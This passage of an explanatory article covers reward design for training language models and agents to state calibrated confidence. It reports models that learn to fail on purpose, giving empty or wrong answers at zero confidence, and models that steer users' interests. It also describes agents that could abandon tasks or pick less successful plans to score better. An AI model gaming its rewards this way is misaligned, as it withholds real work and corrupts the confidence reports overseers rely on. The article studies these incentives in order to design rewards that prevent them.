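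Q-learning also sustained cooperation without selection in three of five runs, with the model cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last choice, so it mostly cooperated just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. As a result, it overestimated the value of cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues could mostly prevent this by moving each model to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another model received the benefit of what it gave up. Moving the models didn't work well in their simulation of a news site, where models predicted which articles people would click. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Selecting between models raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, models trained with selection had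 changed the users more than equally accurate models trained without it.

Krueger and colleagues designed these environments to reward steering, so the results are little evidence of how often it happens in real systems. Hudson later found steering too, but in experiments that deliberately trained models with rewards for influencing the user's choice.

### Why a model might fail on purpose

A language model that answers a question and states its confidence has a more direct way to make the outcome predictable. It forecasts whether its own answer is correct, and it can make that outcome certain by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

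Suppose a model's best answer has a chance s of being correct, and the model honestly reports s as its confidence. If the reward is minus the squared error, the expected reward is −s(1 − s), which is −0.25 for an even chance. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, the highest reward possible. Adding 1 for a correct answer changes the expected reward to

s − s(1 − s) = s²,

which rises with s, so the model should give its best answer. With log loss in place of squared error, adding 1 isn't enough. An even chance earns 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19, and deliberate failure still earns 0.

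| Chance of being correct | Minus squared error | 1 if correct, minus squared error | 1 if correct, minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate failure) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that the reward in the third column is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states that answer's true chance of being correct. This reward is 1 minus the loss (p − y)² + (1 − y), the same loss that came from selling an expert shares at rising prices.

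The proof extends to other proper losses. If a correct answer earns λ, a calibrated model that is correct with probability s has expected reward λs − H(s), where H(s) is its expected loss. The expected reward never falls as s rises if the slope H′(s) never exceeds λ. For squared error the slope is 1 − 2s, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For log loss the slope is log((1 − s)/s), which grows without limit as s approaches 0, so no fixed λ is enough for every s.

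Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, let the extra reward for a correct answer depend on the stated confidence. They show that a proper reward never favours deliberate failure if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at confidences close to 0, because the advantage of a correct answer can only grow as confidence rises. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus the log loss, deliberate failure has the higher expected reward when the chance of being correct is below about 0.648. If squared error with double weight replaces the log loss, the threshold is 0.5.

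A designer who wants to use log loss can give it less weight and limit how extreme the stated confidence can be. For example, a weight of about 0.19 is safe if confidences stay between 1/203 and 202/203.

### What the combined reward does in practice

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

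| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On other datasets the error was still large, though less than half that of the model rewarded only for correctness. In a separate experiment on maths problems, the combined reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7%.

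Part of the improvement came from asking the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without that step, the HotpotQA calibration error was 0.09. But the same step lowered the error of the model rewarded only for correctness just from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered more. Damani and colleagues got similar results with two other models, although with Qwen3-8B the error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

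They also tested squared error alone, starting from a model that already answered well. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration was perfect. When they applied the same reward only to the part of the output where the model assessed its answer and stated its confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08. This works like a stop-gradient, because the reward for accurate confidence no longer trains the model's choice of answer.

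Damani and colleagues got mixed results with log loss plus 1. When they used it to train a model to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution after seeing at most five draws, the model learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. On HotpotQA, however, accuracy stayed at 59.5%.

Tan and colleagues found similar variation when they trained a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the hardest questions in three datasets was:

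| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 42% | 21% |
| Minus squared error | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 32% | 0% | 10% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 31% | 40% | 20% |

The model kept most of its accuracy under the rewards that gave no incentive to fail, but the rewards that did give one had very different effects on different datasets. On the hardest BigMath problems, the model rewarded only for correctness succeeded about a third of the time, so failing on purpose should often have increased the reward under log loss plus 1. Yet accuracy fell by only five points. Training doesn't always produce the behaviour that earns the most reward, and it is hard to predict when it will.

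### Objections to the combined reward

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that rewarding a model for both accuracy and calibration reduces its accuracy. They prove that if a model is overconfident, and its confidence tends to be higher when it is right, then training steps that improve calibration conflict with those that improve accuracy. Lowering the model's average confidence can make it less likely to produce its most confident answers, which are more often correct.

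This is consistent with the theorem from Damani and colleagues, which establishes which behaviour earns the most reward but not whether training will reach it. Ma and colleagues reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and use each reward to train only its own part of the output. They also compare confidence with the model's average accuracy over several attempts at the question, which is less noisy than a single result. On five maths benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, they report 4.3% higher accuracy than with the combined reward, a bigger difference than the other two papers suggest. On Tan and colleagues' hardest questions, for example, the combined reward lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points compared with rewarding correctness alone.

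Another objection is that the combined reward gives a model little incentive to improve on very hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 10% raises the expected reward by only 0.01, compared with 0.10 under a reward for correctness alone. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies models that use tools such as web search, points out that the lowest combined reward for a correct answer equals the highest for a wrong one. It proposes a margin, so that a correct answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong answer never earns more than 0. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combined reward but also uses confidence that the model states while reasoning.

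### Confidence over a whole task

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, such as finding and buying a product online. If it states its chance of success at every step, a person can take over when that chance falls too low. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) propose scoring each forecast against the final outcome with a strictly proper loss, then taking a weighted average of the losses. If the weights are fixed and positive, the agent minimizes its expected loss only by forecasting honestly at every step.

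Averaging an agent's forecasts before scoring them, instead of averaging the scores, can reward exaggeration. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success at the first step, and at the second learns that the chance is either 70% or 30%. Its honest forecasts average 60% or 40%, which is 10 points from the updated chance. The agent can lower its expected loss by exaggerating the second forecast to 90% or 10%, which brings the average to 70% or 30%.

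Raghu and colleagues tested this score on 201 completed attempts at customer service tasks by the language model Gemma 4 31B. The model usually stated a confidence of 90% or more. Rescaling these numbers to match past results lowered the average log loss by 5.67 but changed the AUC by only 0.01, because the forecasts stayed in nearly the same order. Even then, the forecasts were barely better than stating the overall success rate every time.

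Tasks that run out of steps are harder to score. In a shopping test, 145 of 308 tasks reached the step limit before the agent had succeeded or failed. If we count these as failures, the best forecast is the chance that the agent will succeed within the limit, which can be lower than its chance of success with more steps.

Raghu and colleagues warn against using their score on its own as a reward for the agent's actions. Their proof assumes the agent's behaviour is fixed. If the score also trains that behaviour, the agent can lower its loss by changing which situations it gets into. In the extreme case, it could abandon every task at the first step and forecast a 0% chance of success. They recommend keeping the agent's behaviour fixed and using the score to train a separate part of the system that estimates confidence.

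Adding 1 to the reward for success removes the incentive to give up, but the reward can still favour a plan that is less likely to succeed. Suppose an agent states its confidence before and after the first step of a task. Its reward is 1 for success, minus the average squared error of the two forecasts. Plan A succeeds 60% of the time, but the agent learns nothing about the outcome until the end. Plan B succeeds 55% of the time, and the first step shows whether it will work.

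| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Expected squared error, first forecast | 0.24 | 0.2475 |
| Expected squared error, second forecast | 0.24 | 0 |
| Expected reward | 0.36 | 0.426 |

Plan B fails more often but earns more because its second forecast is always right. The reward s² protects against this for a single answer, but not when an action also affects how predictable the outcome is at later steps.

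In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) combined the two goals when training a live agent on simulated household tasks. Each step earned credit for the task's final outcome and for the accuracy of the confidence stated at that step. The agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate didn't drop. An action received no credit for the accuracy of later forecasts, so the training algorithm didn't directly reward choices like Plan B. Selecting between agents by their total reward could bring that incentive back, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

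Hathidara also added a small reward to keep the stated confidence away from 0 and 1. In one version, the combined reward isn't strictly proper, because an agent with a 90% chance of success would get the highest expected reward by stating about 79%.

The results come from one training run of each version. The agent mostly learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It had more trouble telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. A person would need to make that distinction when deciding whether to let the agent continue or have it start again.
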